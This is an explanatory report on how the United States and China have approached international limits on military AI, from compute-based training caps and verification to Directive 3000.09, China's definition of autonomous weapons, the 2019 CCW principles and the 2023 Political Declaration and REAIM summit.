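# United States and Chinese positions on international limits to military AI development

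## What a limit on military AI can restrict, and how states accept or refuse one

Military artificial intelligence (AI) covers more than weapons. In their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the Pentagon advisers Steene and Jenks (2023) include software that helps commanders decide, fuses intelligence data, runs payrolls and supports recruitment and promotion. Since 2023 governments have produced a series of international texts on military AI: a political declaration led by the United States, the documents of three summits, several resolutions of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly and a few understandings between the American and Chinese presidents. Most of these texts concern how armed forces use AI and who takes the decisions. Whether Washington or Beijing would accept limits on training AI models in its own defence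 programmes can only be inferred from what the two governments have accepted and refused on related matters. Defence programmes here means AI development run by or for a state's armed forces or intelligence services.

### Four kinds of restriction

| What the rule restricts | Example | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes a decision | Only a person may order a nuclear launch | At the moment of decision |
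| How armed forces use a system | Operators may use a targeting aid at sea but not in cities | During operations |
| Which weapons they may field | No army may deploy a weapon that selects human targets by itself | Before deployment |
| How developers build and train models | No one may train a model with more than a set amount of computation | Before any military use |

Diplomats usually call the rule on who decides "human control". It requires people, rather than software, to make specified decisions. Governments disagree on how much human involvement this requires. An officer might have to approve every strike, or only the overall mission, with software then picking the targets. In either case, a state that accepts human control keeps the technology but changes its procedures.

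A state gives up more under a ban on fielding. Much of the diplomacy concerns autonomous weapons (called "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in UN texts), which select and engage targets without further human action once activated. A state that renounced them would give up finished weapons, though its engineers could keep developing the software.

A training limit is a rule on how large or capable an AI model may be made. It applies much earlier than the other restrictions, when a model is still acquiring its abilities from data and may have no military customer. The same general-purpose model can later write code for a bank and sort intercepted messages for an intelligence service. To be effective, a training limit therefore has to cover both companies and defence ministries. If it covered only military training, a ministry could buy a model that a company had trained for the civilian market,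 and if it covered only companies, the ministry could train its own. Covering both means that the limit applies inside defence programmes before anything has been used in war.

A text can mention development without limiting training. Steene and Jenks point out that one paragraph of the US-led declaration covers the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, while other paragraphs cover their use. In that paragraph, states undertake to have senior officials oversee the work, which a government could do in full while training a model of any size.

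### What a training limit would measure

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a model learns. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% utilisation, takes 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

Most people who draft such limits would rather cap what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, acknowledges this problem and limits computing operations instead, because they are relatively easy to define and count in advance.

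There is little agreement on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four name thresholds, and the level above which they would ban training outright ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. On the example's 10,000 chips, the lowest limit would bar any run longer than about three days, while the highest would allow a run of nearly eight years. Three of the four proposals add a lower tier in which developers may train only under licence or monitoring.

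Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so the draft treaty bases its figures on the algorithms of mid-2025 and leaves revisions to a technical body. Developers can also keep modifying a finished model, a process called post-training. Many existing models are public and nobody can recall them, so the draft would cap their further post-training at 10²³ operations.

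The link between computation and risk is less certain still for military systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) hypothesizes that risk follows computation more closely in military applications than in AI generally, and its case for verified limits depends on research confirming this. One reason to doubt the hypothesis is that software small enough to run on a drone may need very little training computation and still choose a target. A cap at 10²⁶ operations would therefore apply to the large general-purpose models that armed forces might use for intelligence, planning or cyber operations, but not to many autonomous weapons.

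One practical advantage of limiting computation is that large training runs occupy a lot of hardware for a long time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines how inspectors might oversee the use of thousands of chips over several months to check compliance with rules, including military limits. The methods would have to detect violations by a state determined to hide them, while protecting that state's models, data and code from theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) looks for ways to rule out large training runs while letting chips continue permitted work. One weakness it identifies is that small data centres that inspectors had dismissed as harmless might train a large model together over a network. Both papers offer designs, but a defence ministry might not accept a design that suits a commercial data centre.

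### What states commit themselves to

Governments can accept a rule in several forms, and the differences in what they then owe are large.

The lightest way for a state to accept a limit is to endorse a political declaration, a public statement of commitments that is not legally binding. Steene and Jenks write that endorsing the US-led declaration neither changes a state's existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. Endorsing states do promise to carry out the listed measures and to release "appropriate information" about how they do so. A state that breaks such a promise violates no law, but it may damage its reputation. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* describes significant moral and political incentives to comply.

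A General Assembly resolution carries the Assembly's authority but is a recommendation, as a UN guide to the Assembly's decisions explains. It does not bind even the states that voted for it. A commission of the Institut de Droit International (1987), a learned society of international lawyers, concluded that the Assembly cannot make rules that bind states in their relations with each other, but that its recommendations may contribute to the progressive development of international law. A government that dislikes where the law on a subject is heading therefore has some reason to vote against a resolution even if it imposes no obligations.

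Two presidents can also reach an understanding, which they may issue as a joint text or describe in separate accounts. The United States told the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, that the president can enter into non-binding instruments without the approval of Congress. If an instrument could have a significant impact on foreign policy, the administration has to send the text to Congress afterwards and, with some exceptions, publish it. A later president can presumably drop such an understanding without congressional approval too.

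The wording helps to tell a non-binding text from a binding one. American drafters reserve "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for instruments that create legal rights and obligations. The US-led declaration follows this practice, so states "should" take its measures and endorsing states "will" implement them. The word "agreement" is a less reliable sign. The United States urged the Commission to stop using it for non-binding texts because that use would confuse everybody, but the Commission's drafting committee kept it, as its chair reported in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026). The committee's definition covers written agreements that do not "as such" create rights or obligations under international law. The words "as such" allow for the possibility that a non-binding text may still have legal relevance, for instance as evidence of how states interpret a treaty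 they have already joined.

A treaty is the only one of these forms designed to create legal duties. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law to justify failing to do so. Signature alone usually creates fewer obligations. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* states that when a treaty requires ratification, a signatory has not yet consented to be bound, but must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. In the United States, ratification of a treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, which a political declaration does not need.

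### What a vote signals

Resolutions on military matters normally start in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. It votes on a draft and recommends it to the full Assembly, which votes again within a few weeks. Governments can change their vote in between.

A state that votes yes supports the text as a recommendation. A co-sponsor goes further by putting its name to the draft, and usually has a say in revisions. A no vote records opposition but does not stop the text if enough other states vote in favour.

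Abstentions are harder to interpret. A state may abstain because it supports a resolution's aim but objects to one paragraph, or because it opposes the whole text but does not want to be grouped with the states voting no. In either case, it in effect lets the resolution pass without endorsing it. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, members who abstain count as not voting, so only yes and no votes determine the majority. Recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security need two thirds. If 90 of the 193 members voted yes, 45 voted no and 58 abstained, such a resolution would pass with the support of fewer than half the membership.

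The best evidence of why a state voted as it did is usually its explanation of vote, a statement its delegation makes on the record. Delegations can also ask for a separate vote on part of a draft, which sometimes shows which sentence a government could not accept. But forcing a vote does not always signal an objection to the text. The UN's *Action Phase*, a guide written for student simulations of the Assembly, notes that governments sometimes do so to show how isolated a rival is or to put pressure on it over another issue.

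About 80% of UN General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, which means that no state asks for a vote. A government with considerable objections may join a consensus even if it would have found it difficult to vote yes, so consensus is weaker evidence of support than a recorded yes.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, decide only by consensus, so a formal objection from any one of them prevents a decision. The United States or China can therefore block a text there, whereas either can be outvoted on a resolution in the UN General Assembly in New York. Sponsors of a CCW text tend to soften it until the most reluctant government can tolerate it. When the two powers both accept a CCW document, they may share a view, or negotiators may have already removed whatever either of them would have refused.

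### Four questions for every text

How much a given text reveals about training limits on defence programmes depends on four questions.

1. Does it reach development? Rules on use or human control leave a state free to train what it likes. Where a text does mention development, it matters whether states accept a ceiling or only promise care, testing and oversight.
2. Does it bind? A government may sign up to a non-binding principle precisely because it can abandon it later at little cost.
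3. Can anyone outside the state check compliance? This is separate from legal force. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds its parties and has no inspection system.
4. Does it cover classified work? A rule may apply to "military AI" in general and still leave every secret programme to the judgement of the government that runs it.

Whether a limit covers classified work matters most in practice. If governments agreed to pause the training of the largest models but exempted national security, as is common in technology regulation, the pause would only stop companies from training such models for the market. A defence ministry could still train one in its own data centre or pay a company to do so under a classified contract. The finished model would be just as capable as a commercial one, and little would prevent the state from later using it for civilian purposes.

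An exemption of this kind would make little difference to most countries, because their armed forces could not train a model of that size. The United States and China have the most to exempt because they have the leading AI companies, very large stocks of chips and defence establishments that want the resulting models. Each would also have to judge what the other was doing under its exemption. A government that could not see into its rival's classified programmes would have a strong reason to insist on keeping its own out of the pause.

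## 2012 to 2022: the first US and Chinese positions on autonomous weapons

The United States and China had each spent years setting out a position on autonomous weapons by February 2023, when governments held the first summit on military AI. The United States had written rules for its own armed forces and opposed negotiating a treaty. China favoured a treaty banning only the use of autonomous weapons, which it defined very narrowly.

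### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

US policy rests on Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon-wide internal order first issued as the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The January 2023 revision, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept the central rule that designers must make sure a weapon's commanders and operators retain "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

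The department did not define "appropriate" in either version, but it did set requirements. Engineers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time (and, in the 2023 version, the area) its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators need controls they can readily understand and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

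Pentagon policy did not require a person to approve each shot. A commander could exercise the required judgment well before the weapon fired, by deciding where and when to launch it. The policy never used the phrase "human in the loop", the usual term for a person who approves each attack, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

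The definitions determine which weapons need approval from senior officials. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not.

Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are in both groups. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended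 targets later change substantially.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. The 2012 version limited this exemption to defending installations and platforms with people on them, and the 2023 version added uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some electronic jammers, are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. In 2012 the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews when the services buy or modify such weapons.

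The directive therefore allows any autonomous weapon that the officials approve. Outsiders have little evidence of how strict the officials are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and reported that a Pentagon official, asked about this in January 2023, would not comment on individual systems. The revision did not tighten the policy much. An unnamed official quoted by the US Department of Defense called it "a clarification, not a major change", and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it turned a vague process into a clear procedure without imposing major new limits on development.

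Requiring approval before formal development was the closest the United States came in this period to restricting how its own programmes build military AI, but this would not work as a limit on training AI models. In Pentagon procurement, formal development starts only after a project has matured its technology, and by then engineers may already have trained the model that will guide the weapon. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon, so even a very large model for analysing intelligence would not need this approval.

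### Ethical principles and existing law

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for all the department's AI, and the 2023 directive applies them to autonomous weapons.

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
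- Traceable: relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and design.
- Reliable: each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them.
- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

These principles predate the Trump administration's changes to defence policy since 2025. They govern how carefully the department develops AI but do not limit the size of the models it builds. The principle of reliability comes closest to a restriction, because a general-purpose model has more uses than its developers can list. But the department could comply by training the model first and then defining and testing each military use.

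American diplomats took the same approach to Geneva. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the CCW's group of governmental experts, proposed identifying characteristics of these weapons and advised against negotiating a definition. A treaty ban would need a definition, so this also made a ban harder to draft. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) recorded that the United States, France, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law when the group met in April 2018. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wanted a ban.

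Washington proposed instead to rely on the law of war, which already applies to every weapon, and to have each state review its own weapons. It also argued that if autonomy makes attacks more precise, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that collects CCW documents, lists a 2018 US paper on the "humanitarian benefits" of the technology.

### China's ban on use

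In a December 2016 paper, China supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons. On 13 April 2018 its delegation went further, telling the expert group that it wanted to negotiate and conclude a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the delegation said China supported a ban on use but not on development or production. According to Wareham, the campaign added China, with an asterisk, to its list of 26 states in favour of a ban.

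A state that renounces only the use of a weapon can still develop, produce and stockpile it, and could break the promise within hours. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, prohibited the use of chemical weapons, but several of its parties went on making and storing them for decades. A ban on use would also not have affected the Chinese air force's competition to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania (2018) pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the air force released details of the competition on the day of the Chinese statement.

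China had submitted a position paper a few days earlier that did not repeat its support for a protocol. In it, China described lethal autonomous weapons by five features:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
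5. Evolution: it learns by interacting with its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Of the five, only evolution concerns how an AI system acquires its abilities. It refers to a device that keeps learning by itself, however much computation developers used to train it beforehand. The same paper opposed any "prejudged outcome" that might impede the development of AI technology.

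### China's papers of 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 China widened the subject from autonomous weapons to military AI as a whole. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, described the new position paper as the country's first proposal for regulating military AI, Xinhua (2021) reported. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) called on states to keep relevant weapons under human control and to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It said that major countries in particular should not seek "absolute military advantage". It also opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" in technology policy, presumably a reference to American restrictions on technology exports. China's later paper to the CCW, China (2025), still cited the document.

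In one sentence of its 2021 paper, China asked countries to "enhance self-restraint on AI research and development activities". Neither government published anything closer to a limit on building military AI in this period. But China did not specify what states should refrain from, set a threshold or propose a way to check compliance. Self-restraint leaves each government to judge its own programmes, and the ministry also wrote in the paper of countries "developing advanced weapon systems" for legitimate defence.

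China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) turned these ideas into a proposal for the CCW. States would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons, defined as those with all five features from 2018, and regulate acceptable ones. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with humanitarian law, for instance by distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Each country would decide how to regulate them. China repeated its call for self-restraint in research and development, and warned that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence and even the right to use the technology peacefully.

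### One munition under both definitions

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose one of these drones searches for air-defence radars, its software chooses which radar to attack, and an operator can recall it by radio until the final dive.

This munition is autonomous under the US definition, with or without the recall function. "Any radar of this type" is a class of targets, so the operator has not selected a specific group. The munition is also not defending a base or a ship, so senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver. If the manufacturer removed the search function, so that the munition could only home in on a radar that an operator had picked, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need the review.

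China's five features give a different result.

| Feature | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, its warhead can kill |
| Autonomy | Doubtful: the software picks the target, but the operator can still intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | No, the operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate effect | No, it attacks only radars |
| Evolution | No, its software does not change in flight |

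The munition has at most two of the five characteristics in China's definition, so China's proposed ban would not cover it. If it also complied with humanitarian law, it would probably count as acceptable, and China would decide for itself how to regulate it. The American definition is far wider than the Chinese one but leads to a review rather than a ban, so either army could field the munition.

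The result is less clear if the enemy jams the radio link, as armies routinely do to each other's drones. The munition is still autonomous under the US directive. Under the Chinese proposal, it still lacks at least two of the five features, so it is not unacceptable, but it hardly qualifies as acceptable because nobody can now suspend it. China did not explain what states should do with a weapon that fits neither category.

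### Is the Chinese definition a serious offer?

Critics argue that China offered to ban a weapon that no army wants. Kania observed that a weapon would fall outside China's definition if it had even limited human involvement, could tell legitimate targets from others, or had a fail-safe shutdown. Such a ban could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising all other autonomous weapons. She contrasted the definition with a 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms, which describes an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. Because such a weapon distinguishes its targets, it is not indiscriminate and would fall outside the proposed ban.

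The ban would also have placed few new limits on Beijing. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and Kania expected China's armed forces to avoid uncontrollable weapons anyway because their command culture is centralized. She suggested that China might have meant to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion on the subject matters more. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found "many shades of grey" in how China understands the human role, despite its repeated support for a legal ban.

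China's proposal can also be read more favourably. The model it named for its ban, the CCW's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, is also narrow. The protocol covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and prohibits their use and transfer but not their development. Both the United States and China joined it. A government that wanted a treaty the major powers could accept might well begin with a small category of weapons that everyone finds repellent. In 2022 China also left its list of features open to additions and invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. Kania herself cited research showing that China has sometimes accepted arms control agreements that constrained its own forces.

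The critics are right about the scope of the text. Even if China's offer was sincere, it would not have limited development. China's motives are harder to judge, because the United States and others refused to negotiate and so never tested how far Beijing would move. China changed almost nothing in the five features between 2018 and 2022, which is some evidence against the favourable reading.

### What both governments accepted in 2019

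The two governments did accept one common text. In November 2019 CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, and the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019) lists both China and the United States among the participants. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, reprinted the principles in its yearbook. In shortened form they are:

- (a) International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including any autonomous weapons that states may develop.
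- (b) Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- (c) Interaction between humans and machines, which can take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that its use complies with the law.
- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including through a responsible human chain of command.
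- (e) States that study, develop or acquire a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.
- (f) They should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking, and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapon or that it proliferates.
- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology could help them comply with humanitarian law.
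- (i) Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Policy measures should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate forum, since it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

The British disarmament organisation Article 36 (2019) noted that only principle (c) was new that year and that the other ten dated from 2018. Principles (d) to (g) apply to development, but they concern accountability, legal review, security and risk assessment, most of which the Pentagon already required under its 2012 directive.

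Principle (j) matches the Chinese concern about peaceful uses. It is the hardest of the eleven principles to reconcile with a training limit, because such a limit would also restrict models that companies build for civilian customers.

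## 2023: the US Political Declaration and the first REAIM summit

Until 2023, governments discussed military AI mostly as a question of autonomous weapons. Since then, according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, policymakers have paid increasing attention to AI across the armed forces. Two texts with this wider scope appeared in The Hague on 16 February 2023. Both the United States and China endorsed the Call to Action of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but China did not join the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

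### The Call to Action

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the summit, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The summit resulted from a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that asked the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). It produced a call to action, which fell far short of a treaty.

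The Call to Action contains 25 points, none of them legally binding. States pledge "to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use military AI, according to text quoted by Courthouse News. They also promise safeguards and human oversight, and invite one another to draw up national strategies and principles. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, judged that the document mainly urges states to recognise AI's growing military importance and the need for safety and ethical standards. In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, Kahn (2024) concluded that it introduces no substantial new measures. According to Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, critics at the time criticised the lack of any provision on AI-guided drones or on the risk that AI might escalate a conflict.

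Counts of the endorsers differ slightly. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), put the number at more than 60 countries, out of more than 80 with attendees at the summit. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, counts 57 governments. They include every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse.

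The text was general enough for both powers to accept easily. China's endorsement shows that it was at least willing to support broad commitments on military AI outside the UN, at a summit run by two American allies. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that China still recommended working through the UN, while the United States presented its own framework.

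### The Declaration's ten measures

The State Department released that framework, the Political Declaration, on the last day of the summit. This surprised some attendees, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*. The February version listed twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* set out in full. No other government publicly endorsed that version. American diplomats negotiated individual words with other governments to win their endorsement, according to Depp's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024).

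The declaration's final text has ten measures. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI rules, gives its date as 9 November 2023 (*Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023).

| Measure | What states should do (November 2023) | Change from the February draft |
|---|---|---|
| A. Principles | Ensure that their military organisations "adopt and implement these principles" | February asked states to adopt and publish principles, without specifying these ones |
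| B. Law | Take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", so that use complies with international law; consider using AI to protect civilians | "Effective steps" became "appropriate steps"; the part on protecting civilians is new |
| C. Senior oversight | Have senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of high-consequence capabilities | February covered "all" such capabilities and had no adverbs |
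| D. Bias | Take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias | February had "deliberate steps" |
| E. Care | Ensure that relevant personnel exercise "appropriate care" | February added "including appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| F. Auditing | Make methods, data sources and documentation "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | February required auditable methods but did not name the auditors |
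| G. Training of personnel | Teach people who use AI, or approve its use, what it can and cannot do | The risk of automation bias is new |
| H. Defined uses | Give each capability "explicit, well-defined uses" and engineer it for them | None |
| I. Testing | Test safety, security and effectiveness rigorously over the whole life cycle; check that self-learning systems keep their safety features | Almost none |
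| J. Safeguards | Have "appropriate safeguards" against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | February asked states to build these abilities into every system |

Measure G covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. Training should therefore enable officers to reject the software's suggestions.

The word "unintended" in measure D is deliberate, because a military may want some kinds of bias. Steene and Jenks, one of whom helped to develop the Declaration, give the example of an army short of air-defence officers, which might want its promotion-screening software to favour them. They also explain that testing and safeguards should be stricter where a failure would do more harm, so a payroll program needs less of both than a weapon.

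The numbered list in the November text no longer includes two practices, the nuclear clause and one that asked states to keep discussing the measures and to consider how to apply them when exporting military AI. Depp writes that the drafters abandoned the promise of further discussion, but it remains among the commitments at the end of the text. Only the reference to exports was lost from the second practice.

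Depp considers the other changes either improvements or very minor, and singles out measure F as a stronger commitment than before. It is stronger in one respect, because developers now have to make their methods transparent as well as auditable. But Steene and Jenks state that the measure, as reworded, is not meant to let anyone outside a country's own defence establishment understand or audit its work. An American inspector would therefore have no right under the measure to examine a British model, or a Chinese one if China joined.

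Several other edits loosened the text. The February version required engineers to design in the ability to shut a system down, while the November version gives that ability only as an example of a suitable safeguard. Measure E no longer contains the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses for autonomous weapons, although measure G still calls for "context-informed judgments" from users. These concessions presumably helped attract dozens of governments.

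If the defence ministry of an endorsing state trains a very large model to analyse intelligence, and the model counts as high-consequence, senior officials should oversee the project. The developers should document their data and methods for the ministry's own auditors, define what the model is for, test it for those uses and be able to switch it off. The ministry could follow all of these measures whether it used 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations to train the model. Measure H comes closest to a restriction, but it has the same gap as the Pentagon's principle of reliability.

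The Declaration has an unusually wide scope. Kahn points out that it covers every military use of AI, whereas other agreements of the period, such as the declaration of the UK's AI Safety Summit, applied only to commercial AI. It therefore has no exemption for classified programmes, though one would make little difference because endorsing states choose what information to release about their compliance. The measures refer to military organisations but do not mention civilian intelligence agencies, which may also train or buy large models.

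### Why the nuclear clause disappeared

Under the February draft, states would have kept "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extended the clause beyond the launch order to the warnings and analysis leaders would base it on. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called the clause a central proposal.

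The clause repeated, in the same words, a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made in an August 2022 paper for a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The US Nuclear Posture Review of that year contained similar language.

Depp attributes the deletion to concerns among the governments that Washington wanted to recruit. Many of them have no nuclear weapons and feared that agreeing to constrain such weapons would appear to legitimise them. This is an analyst's account, not an official one, but the list of endorsers makes it plausible. Ireland, Malta and San Marino, which belong to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, joined the Declaration in November, and a sentence on how to control nuclear launches properly would have been awkward for them.

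As far as the evidence shows, China had no part in removing the clause. The episode shows a weakness of using a broad coalition to negotiate limits that matter mainly to a few powers. Depp proposed taking the clause to the five permanent members of the Security Council, and Kahn thought a separate pledge among nuclear powers could be "an easy win". Washington pursued the subject with Beijing directly, and the two presidents reached an understanding on it in November 2024.

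### Endorsers, working groups and present status

By the end of October 2023, more than eight months after the launch, the State Department had not announced any endorsing states. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group on 1 November, during a visit to Britain for the AI Safety Summit. Kahn and Depp count 31 countries in the group, while Steene and Jenks count 32, perhaps because they include the United States.

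The number of endorsing states then grew quickly. The South China Morning Post reported 45 later in November, and *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported 47 on 22 November. Kahn counted 49 in January 2024, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported 54 by March.

More than half of the endorsers are European, but the list published by the U.S. State Department (2023) also includes Libya, Malawi, Morocco and Singapore. The United States, Britain and France were the only nuclear-armed states to have joined by March 2024. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel had not. Norway and the Philippines, which both have close ties to the United States, had not joined either.

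The endorsers held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries. They planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. A senior State Department official said beforehand that the aim was "building practical capacity", according to TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*. For example, a small army could learn from a larger one how to test a system before buying it.

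The second Trump administration does not appear to have renounced the Declaration or publicly reaffirmed it. A US military base still had Vergun's Pentagon news article about the endorsement on its website in 2026. An Air Force Reserve unit also kept the article online in 2025, below a notice that officials had reviewed the site and removed content to align it with the president's executive orders. These pages are only weak evidence of the administration's position, because an old article may stay online after such a review simply because nobody objected to it.

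There is better evidence that the work has lapsed. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* referred to capacity-building "previously done" under the Declaration and suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of it. The administration's general attitude also suggests this. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, 2026, a student paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research). The Declaration is probably still a statement of American policy, but one the administration puts little effort into.

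### Why China stayed out

China came closest to giving a reason for not endorsing the Declaration when it called at The Hague for work through the UN. China has an equal vote in the UN and can count on partners there that distrust Washington, whereas the Declaration began as an American text to which others could propose changes. Analysts also saw rivalry with the United States as a motive. In November 2023, Asia Times, relaying a Breaking Defense report, wrote that Beijing aimed to counterbalance the United States in setting standards for military AI.

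Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* (2026) summarises a harsher Chinese critique, of a later summit document. An analyst named Jin argued that Washington prefers to make "small-circle" rules within its alliance system, and he attributed China's reluctance over the later document to doubts about vague principles such as "responsible use". The first argument fits the 2023 Declaration's origins better than its membership, which includes Libya and Malawi, neither of them an American ally. The second is hard to reconcile with China's endorsement in 2023 of a Call to Action that relied on the same vague word, "responsible".

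Comparing the two texts suggests that China objected less to the declaration's substance than to who had written it. Almost nothing in the ten measures would have forced China's armed forces to reveal or give up a system. But China would have had to release at least some information about how it was carrying out the measures, and it would have endorsed Washington's alternative to a treaty while, at least officially, calling for a treaty.

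China offered its own text in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Most of the initiative concerns civilian AI, but it also calls on all countries, and major countries in particular, to be prudent and responsible in researching, developing and using AI for military purposes. It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development, and supports discussions within the UN on a new institution to govern AI.

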